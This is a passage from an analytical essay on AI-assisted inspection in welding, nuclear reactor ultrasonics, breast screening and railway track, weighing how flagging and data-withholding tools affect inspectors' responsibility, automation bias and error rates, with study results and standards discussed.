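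The researchers' scale runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 4, where one model does. They tested Levels 1 to 3. At Level 1, the models mark suspicious areas, and the inspector reviews all the data and makes every decision. The researchers set the thresholds low to avoid missing defects.

| Model | Defects missed, of 36 | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3 | 7 |
| Object detector | 0 | 4 |
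| Three-dimensional model | 0 | 9 |

Two of the three defects the autoencoder missed were close to the back wall of the part, where their echoes almost merged with the wall's. The third looked smaller than it was because two passes of the scanner had not overlapped enough.

At Level 2, the software accepts a defect automatically if both the autoencoder and the object detector mark it, and sends their disagreements to an inspector. They agreed on 33 defects and disagreed about 14 areas, of which 3 were real defects and 11 were false flags. At Level 3, the three-dimensional model resolved the disagreements instead of an inspector, and the system found all 36 defects with no false flags. It took 94 seconds for one part and 57 for the other. An inspector typically needs about 40 minutes for a sample roughly twice the size, and longer if it has defects.

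The Level 3 result is impressive, but it rests on only 36 defects. A system that missed 8% of such defects would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding all 36. The defects were plastic inserts of known size and shape, and natural flaws such as porosity may be harder to recognise. No inspectors took part, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would have judged the 14 disagreements.

The parts also contained far more defects than an inspector would normally see. Of the object detector's 40 flags, 36 marked real defects. On a production line where most parts are sound, a much smaller share of flags would mark real defects, as in the 10,000-record example.

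Flagging at Level 1 saves little work. The researchers rate human workload at this level as "very high", the same as with no AI, and speed as "slow" rather than "very slow". The large savings begin at Level 2, where the software withholds most of the data, so a company that buys a tool to save money has a reason to move beyond Level 1.

### What the standards expect of the inspector

ASTM's guide covers only software that assists a person, and excludes uses in which nobody reviews the results. It applies only to X-rays. A revision project, ASTM's *WK90068* (2024), would extend it to every test method, but the Japanese Standards Association's contents list for the 2026 volume still shows the 2021 edition.

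ENIQ ties responsibility to what the analyst examines. If the analyst examines all the data and the model only raises alerts, ENIQ holds the analyst responsible. If the analyst looks only at areas the model has marked, ENIQ says the model takes over responsibility for the rest. A model cannot answer to an injured worker, so this is best read as saying that the analyst is no longer responsible for the unmarked areas. Somebody who built, approved or chose the model would have to answer for them instead.

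ENIQ also requires the model to be qualified when a qualified inspector examines everything, because the model's alerts influence the inspector. It recommends the same when the inspector analyses the data first and the model only checks the result, since the two may not stay independent in practice. In April 2026, ENIQ added its machine-learning guidance to the list of practices in its general methodology, which covers the inspection procedure, the equipment and the people.

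Lloyd's Register's advisory *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* leaves responsibility for inspection outcomes with "qualified personnel and organisations". Including organisations matters because they decide how many images an inspector must read in a shift. In welding, Pepper reports that the American Welding Society, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing and the International Organization for Standardization all have committees working on AI in inspection. He expects that future revisions may explicitly require human oversight in all automated systems.

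### The case for holding the inspector responsible

The first premise of the final-decision argument is easy to defend for a flagging tool. The inspector can reject a flag, report a defect that the tool missed, order another scan or refuse to sign. A saved image doesn't change while the inspector thinks, whereas a surgeon may have a fraction of a second to withdraw a needle. Any time pressure on the inspector comes from the schedule, which people can change.

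The second premise also looks stronger than it did for surgical navigation. The inspector doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its score, because the evidence is visible on the screen. If a colleague pointed to a spot on an X-ray, the inspector could judge it without knowing why the colleague had noticed it. The inspector can check a wrong flag in the same way. If the company keeps the image, the flag and the inspector's decision, another expert can repeat the check after an accident.

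Under good conditions, flags also help the inspector find more defects. Suppose an inspector working alone would find 80 of the 100 defects in the example. With the tool, the inspector confirms the 90 flagged defects and still finds some of the other 10. If the inspector's errors were independent of the tool's, the inspector would find 8 of those 10, for a total of 98. A faint crack is often hard for both to detect, so the inspector might find only 3, but the total of 93 is still much better than 80. It would be odd for extra evidence that improves the inspector's work to make the inspector less responsible for it.

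However, the inspector sees only what the scanner recorded. A gap between two passes of an ultrasonic probe can hide part of a defect from both the inspector and the software, as it did in the carbon-fibre test. Checking a false flag is also much easier than noticing a missing one, because the flag shows the inspector where to look. To find the 10 missed defects, the inspector must search 9,415 unflagged records as thoroughly as if there were no tool. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it flags nothing, could make that search less thorough.

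A wrong flag can also do harm after the inspector has rejected it. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested airport security screeners with simulated software that marked possible explosives in X-ray images of bags. In some images, the software marked a harmless object while a gun or knife lay elsewhere. Among the 99 screeners in the final analysis, those who received these misplaced marks missed more knives than those who did not. Weld inspectors have more time than the 15 seconds the screeners had for each bag, but a false mark on a scratch might similarly distract them from a crack a few centimetres away.

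### When most flags are false

Critics of flagging tools worry that inspectors who see many false flags will start to dismiss flags in general, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the 10,000-record example, an inspector who rejected every flag without looking would be right 85% of the time but would dismiss 90 real warnings.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments in which 256 people supervised a quality-control task with an alarm while doing other work. The researchers varied the share of real alarms from 10% to 90%. When half or fewer were real and people could not check them, most people ignored a significant number of the alarms.

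Earlier alarm research found two habits that help explain such behaviour. Some people respond to every alarm or to none. Others match their response rate to the alarm's record: if 15% of alarms are real, they respond to about 15% of them. An inspector who followed up a random 15% of flags would check about 14 of the 90 real ones and dismiss the other 76.

But the cry-wolf effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where people could compare each alarm with the underlying data, and it stayed small when checking took more effort. This supports the final-decision argument, because inspectors can check a flag against the record, which they couldn't do with a bare alarm. However, adding another task affected people's responses, which suggests that this protection depends on workload.

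Evidence from other work is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers in its second experiment ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings, and cites simulator studies that found similar responses at different false-alarm rates. The closest evidence is a 2016 study of inspectors by Marija Bertovic. As Tunukovic and colleagues describe it, inspectors using automated aids often disagreed with the aid when it was right and often agreed with it when it was wrong. Being able to examine the data therefore did not guarantee that they judged the aid well.

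Whether inspectors use the record at all may depend on how much time they have. Checking the 585 flags at two minutes each would take 19.5 hours. Spending ten seconds on each of the 9,415 unflagged records would take another 26 hours. If an employer allows 20 hours for the whole batch, inspectors who check every flag will have half an hour left for everything else.

One way to reduce the problem without raising the threshold is for software to grade its flags, so that the inspector knows which deserve most attention. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes a four-level alarm for subway security, ranging from "danger" to "safe". Another way is to train inspectors in the tools' limitations and the reasons they fail, as Bertovic recommends. If inspectors know that a tool often mistakes a change in thickness for a defect, they can dismiss those flags for a good reason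 and take the others more seriously.

An employer can also check whether its inspectors have stopped taking flags seriously by slipping test images into the normal queue. ASTM recommends measuring performance under the conditions of intended use, with the operator included if an operator will make the decisions. If inspectors reject 30% of correct flags, only 63 of the 90 flagged defects in the example reach the report, and the tool's 90% sensitivity overstates the share of defects that the inspection reports.

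Such a test would also help after an accident. An inspector who had time to open the record of a flagged crack but dismissed it unseen has a weak excuse, because the evidence was one click away. The excuse is much stronger if the employer allowed only seconds for each flag and knew from its own tests that inspectors were rejecting real defects.

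## Tools that decide what the professional does not see

An inspector who reads only the records that software has flagged cannot catch a defect in any of the others, however careful she is. She can also miss defects in the flagged records. If she read every record, she would still have a chance to find what the software missed.

### What reading less costs

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 weld records are defective. The tool flags 585 records, including 90 defective ones, and leaves 10 defective ones among the other 9,415. If an inspector working without the tool finds 80% of defects, she finds 80 by reading all 10,000 records. If she reads only the flagged records, she reads 94% fewer, but at the same sensitivity she finds 80% of 90, which is 72. To find 80, she would need a sensitivity of about 89% on the flagged records.

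The figure of 72 depends on the inspector's errors being independent of the tool's, so that she is as likely to find a defect the tool flagged as one it missed. It also depends on her sensitivity staying at 80% when she reviews fewer items and a higher proportion of them have defects. The calculation counts every defect equally, although one missed crack may matter more than ten missed pinholes.

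Assuming that the tool and the inspector miss defects independently is probably too pessimistic. If faint cracks are hard for both to see, she would have missed many of the 10 withheld defects anyway. She still finds 80 defects if she would have missed all 10, but only 70 if she would have found them all.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) took 114,229 old breast screening scans from one American centre and calculated what would have happened if an AI model had removed the scans it scored as low risk. Radiologists had read every scan. Of the 864 women who had cancer within a year, the radiologists had recalled 716 for further tests.

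| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody would read | 75% | 36% |
| Cancers in those scans | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers in the remaining scans | 641 | 815 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had missed | 66 | 129 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

At the higher cut-off, radiologists had caught 63% of the cancers in the scans the software would have removed, and 90% of those in the rest. The software's errors therefore overlapped with the radiologists'. If the errors had been independent, removing the scans would have lost about 185 of the cancers the radiologists caught, rather than 141. But 141 is still a fifth of all the cancers they caught, and even perfect reading of the remaining scans could not make up the loss, because those scans contained only 641 cancers, fewer than the 716 the radiologists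 originally found.

The lower cut-off leaves a realistic chance of breaking even. Radiologists would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they previously missed in the remaining scans. A 30% improvement, which Bernstein and colleagues use as an illustration, would be enough, but they stress that nobody knows the true figure.

People may well read a shorter pile differently. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old scans, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% for the radiologists who had read the same scans in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. But they also raised far more false alarms, with a specificity of 67% compared with 98% in ordinary screening. A false alarm in the study had no consequences for a patient, which may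 have made them readier to raise one.

In the weld example, 15% of the records flagged for the inspector would be defective, so the effect might be smaller. Even if she wrongly rejected a third of the sound records among them, she would reject only about 160 good welds. An inspector who read all 9,900 sound records and wrongly rejected only 2% would reject 198. A company could therefore accept a more suspicious inspector without repairing more good welds, and 89% might be achievable. The company would have to measure this, however, because an inspector who reads only flagged records cannot tell whether she has made up for the missing ones.

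### Ultrasonic scans of nuclear reactors

Inspectors look for cracks where dozens of tubes pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The work produces large amounts of ultrasonic data, nearly all of it from undamaged metal, and several inspectors have to review it while the plant is shut down. EPRI, a non-profit research organisation for the energy industry, describes software for this work in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022).

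EPRI tried the software at an American plant in early 2022, starting with data from the plant's previous inspection. The software flagged about 5% of it, and the review took four hours. The analyst thought it would otherwise have taken nearly three days. Many flags came from a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes, so the team retrained the model on three of the plant's own files and checked it against benchmark data. The share flagged fell to 2%.

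The team then ran the retrained model on new data from all 78 tubes. Analysts spent about four minutes on each tube and looked at 463 feet of data instead of 4.4 miles. Their findings matched those of the plant's usual inspection contractor.

The contractor's inspectors reviewed all the data separately in this trial, so nobody had to rely on the software. Their agreement with it is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since a vessel lid with few flaws gives the software few chances to miss one. In an earlier, more demanding test, EPRI ran the software on data from a plant where inspectors had overlooked or misjudged cracks at several inspections in a row. The software flagged 13% of the data, including every flawed region. Those inspectors had all the data, so the results of withholding some of it should be compared with what inspectors actually find rather than with perfect inspection.

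EPRI's main aim is for plants to use the software in their official inspections. In the procedure it outlines, the inspector would review only the regions the software flags, and nobody would review the rest. EPRI says the inspector remains responsible for judging the flagged regions. It also recognises that an inspector cannot find a flaw the software leaves out, so in its proposed qualification test, the examiners would first check whether the software had flagged every flawed region. If it had missed one, the procedure would fail before an inspector looked at anything.

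For a rehearsal of such a test, EPRI used more than five times the usual amount of data, and the software flagged every flawed region. It flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, because test samples contain many more flaws than a working reactor. The model would be frozen for the proposed test, and any later change would invalidate its qualification. A plant that retrained a qualified model during a shutdown, as the team did in the field trial, would therefore have to qualify it again.

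EPRI (2025) reports in *Applying Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Reduce Primary Component NDE Inspection Times* that it completed a second trial of software that flags regions for review in 2023, and that one trial cut a four-day review to about four hours. Plants can already use the software as a backup to an ordinary inspection without qualifying it, and a European company was seeking qualification for official use in 2025. EPRI also suggests using it for the independent second review that the industry requires. The first inspector would still read everything, but the second would read only the flagged regions, so only the first could catch a flaw elsewhere.

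### One radiologist or two

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested that kind of partial withholding on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read each breast scan in Swedish screening. In the trial, software selected which scans needed two readers and which needed only one.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a screening design in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. In earlier studies, 87 to 90% of the cancers detected by screening were in scans that scored 10, so the researchers could expect the remaining 10 to 13% to be in scans read by only one radiologist. They let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone.

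Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual screening by two readers. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The counts of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear scan and the next one, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

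| | AI-supported screening | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Only 7.2% of the scans in the AI group had a score of 10, and radiologists did 44% less reading. They still found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers in the AI group, which is within the limit of 20% more that the researchers set before the trial.

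Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found in the interval, so most of the improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner could help the women who had them. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

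MASAI tested withholding only in combination with other features. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see every scan's risk score. The researchers hoped the scores would create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less ready to recall women with low scores and more ready to recall those with high ones. The help on high-risk scans may have more than made up for the loss of a second reader on the others. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, adds that the trial covered one AI system, one make of scanner and one round of screening. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

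In a Spanish study, radiologists did not read low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), workload fell by 63.6% and detected cancers rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) reports that the study included 31,301 women and that the researchers want further research on the legal and safety questions raised by unread scans.

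The rise in detection is a net figure, so some cancers in the unread scans could still be missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* suggests that there would be a few, mostly ones that are hard to detect. The software gave its lowest score to 26 of 1,254 cancers. Screening had detected 3 of these, and the other 23 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A woman with one of those 3 cancers would have been worse off if nobody had read her scan, even if the new system found more cancers overall.

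### Fewer walks and drives along the track

American railways wanted to inspect track in person less often where they run automated inspection systems. Since 1971, federal rules have set how often people must inspect the track, which is twice a week for most busy lines. The automated systems are mounted on locomotives or railcars and measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their alignment.

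The railways' pilot programmes produced good results on track geometry. According to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* (2024), BNSF Railway cut its rate of geometry defects by 63% on its main line between Los Angeles and Chicago, and Norfolk Southern cut its rate nearly fivefold on one division. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that BNSF's combination of machines and fewer visual inspections found 4.54 defects per 100 miles, against 0.01 for visual inspections alone. Finding more defects is consistent with a falling defect rate, because a railway that finds defects early can repair them and have fewer later.

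In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted a five-year waiver that any railway may use. The railways had asked to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The agency allowed once a week. This was the most common frequency in the test programmes, and the agency wanted railways to demonstrate it widely before it considered a further cut. The main conditions are:

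- An automated system must measure all main tracks and sidings at least once a month, and a qualified person must review the data.
- Railways must protect trains from serious geometry defects as soon as that person confirms them, and from all others within 24 hours. Serious means that trains would have to slow down by at least two of the speed classes that federal rules define.
- Each group of lines must stay at or below 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, twice-weekly inspections resume the following week.
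- Railways must train the affected inspectors, send the agency monthly reports for publication, and report any derailment on these lines within 24 hours.

According to BMWED, the union that represents track inspectors, Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern lines on 5 April. The union gave July starting dates for CSX and BNSF's northern lines, and estimated that nearly a third of the largest railways' track would then be under the waiver. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, reports that Norfolk Southern joined in August.

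BMWED supports more automated measurement but not fewer visual inspections. It says only a person can detect 74% of track defects, including bad fasteners, rotten ties and washed-out ballast (the stone under the track). A geometry system does not check for loose fasteners at all, so improving its accuracy or moving its threshold would not help. The 10 missed welds were a different problem, because the weld tool examined those records and wrongly passed them.

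The union supports its case with the railways' own reports. In the first month of reduced inspections on BNSF's southern lines, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157. These totals don't show that people are better at finding the same kinds of defect. In an earlier set of BNSF figures, about 98% of the 7,142 defects people found did not concern geometry. Machines found 719 geometry defects and people found 156, although people found at least 42 serious ones and machines only 10.

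The railways reply that track geometry also reveals other problems, because rotting ties or shifting ballast eventually move the rails and the machines detect the movement. This is a reasonable argument about slow decay, but a flood can wash out ballast in an afternoon, weeks before the next automated run. The railways will still make special inspections after storms, but other sudden defects may go unseen until the inspector's next visit. If visits are evenly spaced and the inspector always spots the defect at the next one, going from two visits a week to one doubles the average wait from 1.75 days to 3.5.

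Norfolk Southern argued that fewer routine visits made the remaining ones better. During its pilot, inspectors found more defects in switches and other complicated track, which the company attributed to the extra time they had to examine it. Brad Kerchof, the company's former director of research and tests, told FreightWaves that inspectors who know their lines can still find non-geometry defects with fewer visits. He also worried that railways would use the change to employ fewer inspectors. Each remaining inspector would then have more track to cover and would lose the extra time.

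The waiver's defect limits cannot settle this disagreement, because they count only geometry defects found by the automated systems. Loose fasteners could become more common without triggering a return to the second weekly inspection. The monthly reports include what people find, and the agency can pause or withdraw the waiver. But if people inspect less, they may report fewer defects, which could look like an improvement.

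### Who answers for an unread record

Suppose one of the 10 withheld weld defects causes a pipe to burst. The inspector had carefully read all 585 flagged records and signed the report. The first two premises of the final-decision argument both fail for the defect's record. She could not have rejected a weld whose record she never saw, and she had no evidence to judge whether the tool should have passed it. Responsibility must fall on the people whose decisions kept the record from her, as ENIQ's guidance also implies.

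Whoever validated the tool may be responsible for a missed flaw if they tested it only on thick plates and it was then used on a thin pipe. EPRI's training data contained real cracks running along the tubes but none running around them, so its developers added artificial ones. Whoever approves that model for detecting cracks that run around a tube should be able to explain why artificial examples were enough.

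Someone also set the threshold. In the earlier example, that person chose the middle threshold over the low one, accepting 7 more misses to avoid 990 false flags. They could not know which welds would be affected, but they could know roughly how many and could have chosen differently. They therefore meet the control and knowledge conditions for the policy better than the inspector does for the weld.

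Using a formula to set the cut-off still involves this choice. Bernstein and colleagues' higher cut-off comes from Youden's J, a standard method that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is greatest. The method gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. With 864 women who had cancer and 113,365 who did not, this means accepting about 9 more missed cancers in exchange for 1,134 fewer false positives. A hospital might consider that exchange fair or terrible, but anyone who adopts the formula accepts it.

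Several people may share the decision about where to set the threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) simulated different uses of AI at a Scottish screening service. The software's vendor had prepared four thresholds, and the researchers chose among them for each arrangement. One arrangement cut the reading workload by 44% and missed one cancer that the usual two readers had found. Another cut it by 37% and missed none. The vendor had recommended adjusting the thresholds before the study began, but the team kept the old ones because of limits on time and governance. This harmed nobody, because every woman in the study still had the usual two readers. In a service that relied on the software, the people who skipped such an adjustment would be responsible for that choice. Adjustment can be necessary.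 When British researchers put Google's system into 12 screening sites for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), the new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting.

Finally, the managers who approve the schedule stop inspectors from opening some records when they allow only 20 hours for a batch or write a procedure that covers only flagged records. A tool's score does not stop an inspector by itself. On the railways, the agency set the minimum number of visits, but each company decides which lines to include and how to group them for the defect limits. A company that averages a bad line with several good ones may keep the reduced schedule on all of them. If a train then derails on the bad line, the company should have to explain the grouping, and the agency should have to explain why it let companies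 propose their own groupings.

None of these people deserves blame just because a defect got through. An inspector who read all the records would have missed 20 of the 100 defects. If seeing only the flagged records lets her concentrate well enough to find 85 of the 90 defects in them, the company misses 15 in total, and the people who introduced the tool made a good decision, including for most of those who depend on the welds. They still owe an explanation to anyone hurt by one of the 10 defects the tool withheld. That explanation would be convincing if they had tested the tool on similar welds, compared inspection using the tool with ordinary inspection, and kept checking afterwards. The MASAI researchers did much of this when they set a limit on extra interval cancers in advance and checked the detection rate after 80,000 women had enrolled.

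It is hard to check afterwards what the tool missed. Inspectors see all 495 false flags and complain about them, but they do not see the 10 misses, so the company is under pressure to flag less. If an inspector reads 500 of the 9,415 unflagged records at random, the sample has a 42% chance of containing at least one of the 10 defects, and an inspector with 80% sensitivity has only a 35% chance of finding at least one. One inspector checking one batch would therefore usually find no missed defects. A company can combine results from many batches, or feed the tool records with known defects, which is another reason to place this duty on the company.

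### Whether accepting the arrangement means accepting its misses

A defender of the final-decision argument can reply that the inspector agreed to see only the flagged records and still signed the report. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, so perhaps the inspector is responsible for what the tool left out.

The reply is right about some people. Kristina Lång led the MASAI trial, helped design it, and read scans in it. She knew why some women would get only one reader. If she had been that reader and missed a cancer that a second radiologist would have caught, she could not fairly say that someone else had imposed the rule. But that would be because she had helped make the rule, and she would be just as responsible if a colleague had read the scan.

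For most professionals, acceptance means much less. An inspector can't seriously accept a tool's misses unless she knows how often it misses defects, and which kinds, and has a real opportunity to refuse or to open the other records. The other MASAI radiologists did not learn the first results until all the women had enrolled. Withholding the results was sensible science, and each radiologist still had every scan on their list to examine, but they could not have accepted a miss rate that nobody had told them. Many track inspectors did not accept the new schedule, since their union fought it. An inspector who obeys it may be to blame for overlooking a loose joint on the weekly visit, but not for failing to find a washout on a day when the company no longer sent anyone.

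Knowingly accepting the risk of other people's errors does not usually make a professional responsible for them. A surgeon accepts that the hospital laboratory sometimes misreads a sample, and a pilot accepts that mechanics sometimes fail to tighten a bolt. If they had good reason to trust the work, we treat that trust as an excuse. Tossing a coin is different because nobody has good reason to think it will give the right answer. An inspector who relies on a well-tested tool is like the pilot. One who knows that nobody has tested the tool on this type of weld, and signs without saying so, is closer to the person tossing the coin.

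The people at risk may not have accepted the tool's misses either. The worker beside the pipe did not agree to the threshold, and the inspector had no authority to agree on his behalf. If she and her manager both accepted the misses, he can question both of them.

The inspector can control what she signs. She can accurately report that she reviewed 585 records selected by software, which lets a reader ask who is responsible for the other 9,415. If she instead reports that she inspected 10,000 welds, she has made a false statement and is responsible for it, because the worker's employer may have put the pipe into service relying on an inspection that never took place.

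## Whether professionals still judge for themselves

A radiologist who reads every scan has the evidence needed to judge a tool's output, but might not use that evidence. The second premise of the final-decision argument, that the professional knows enough to judge the tool's contribution, depends on how people use the evidence they have. Researchers can test this by giving people a tool that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice its errors.

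People can make two kinds of error with such a tool. An error of commission is following a wrong output, such as rejecting a sound weld because software marked it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the tool didn't mark. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a simulated flight, and half of them had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and recommended the wrong action for another 6. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

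Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong recommendations. But they responded correctly to 83 of the other 88 events, compared with 72 for the unaided students, and had a higher total score (88.7 against 83.7). The aid therefore improved the students' work overall but made them much worse at the events where it failed, which are the kind an accident investigator usually has to deal with.

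### Following a wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. To establish trust, the researchers made the first 10 ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

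*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment from 2025. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table shows the results of both experiments, grouped by the readers' level of experience.

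| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. In the second, it protected the most experienced readers completely, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because it sets accuracy after a wrong suggestion against accuracy after a correct one, not against unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the mammogram experiment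 measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a working product.

People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made participants less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human. Replacing a hospital's software with a human adviser would therefore not solve the problem.

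Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked at how far advice moves people. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. A common measure of influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist's first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 60% and the final estimate is 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted almost as much as the expert's own. The experts became more accurate overall, but they also replaced correct judgments with wrong ones after seeing bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. Under a time limit, these errors were no more frequent but were larger.

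The experts may still have been thinking for themselves when they gave the advice a weight near 0.5, since it is sensible to average two independent and equally good estimates. It would be more worrying if they gave good and bad advice the same weight.

### Missing what the tool did not mark

Errors of omission are harder to study, because the researcher needs cases that the tool has missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a test set of 60 mammograms, which included 14 cancers missed by a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the mammograms without AI, then again with the product six weeks later. Their median sensitivity for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

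The readers handled false marks much better. For healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Eye-tracking data may explain the missed cancers. When readers had the AI, they fixed their gaze slightly less often on those cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

This experiment is better evidence than the 2023 mammogram experiment because it used a real product and compared it with unaided reading. But everyone read without AI first. If the readers had become less willing to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen in the same way. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against that explanation, though the change was small. Hall also notes that the readers had little experience with AI. The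 software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set because the researchers had chosen the cases to include many failures.

*MDEF-AI*, a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. This is reasonable to some extent. In the example of 10,000 weld records, 1% of all records are defective, compared with about 0.1% of the unflagged ones (10 of 9,415). But an inspector who knows this may spend less time looking for those 10 defective welds.

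The overall harm from omission errors depends on how often the tool misses something. Suppose a tool marks 90 of 100 cancers, and radiologists' sensitivity to the other 10 falls from 71% to 39%. They would miss about 3 more cancers. If the marks raise their sensitivity to the 90 marked cancers by 4 percentage points, they would find 3 to 4 more. An earlier eye-tracking study, which the Radiological Society of North America describes in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, found that AI improved accuracy and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. That finding and the higher detection in the MASAI trial are both compatible with the later eye-tracking result.

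Taib's team recommends that makers focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. A lower threshold would reduce missed cancers but add marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

Experiments on volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. But the screening readers in Taib's experiment were experts doing a familiar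 task, and they still missed more cancers.

Evidence on industrial inspectors is thinner. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested factory workers at a Siemens site in Zug, Switzerland, who looked for wrong or badly assembled components in images of electronic products. They did better when the AI explained its quality scores, but that comparison doesn't show how many defects they would have found without AI. Bertovic's 2016 study, in which inspectors judged an aid's output poorly, predates current software. An experiment like Taib's with certified weld inspectors and unmarked cracks would be far more informative. Until someone runs one, it would be a mistake to apply a 32-point fall in sensitivity to welding.

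### Whether professionals lose the skill to check

A professional who has used a tool for years may no longer be able to do the work well without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) performed without AI before and after the doctors began using AI regularly. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

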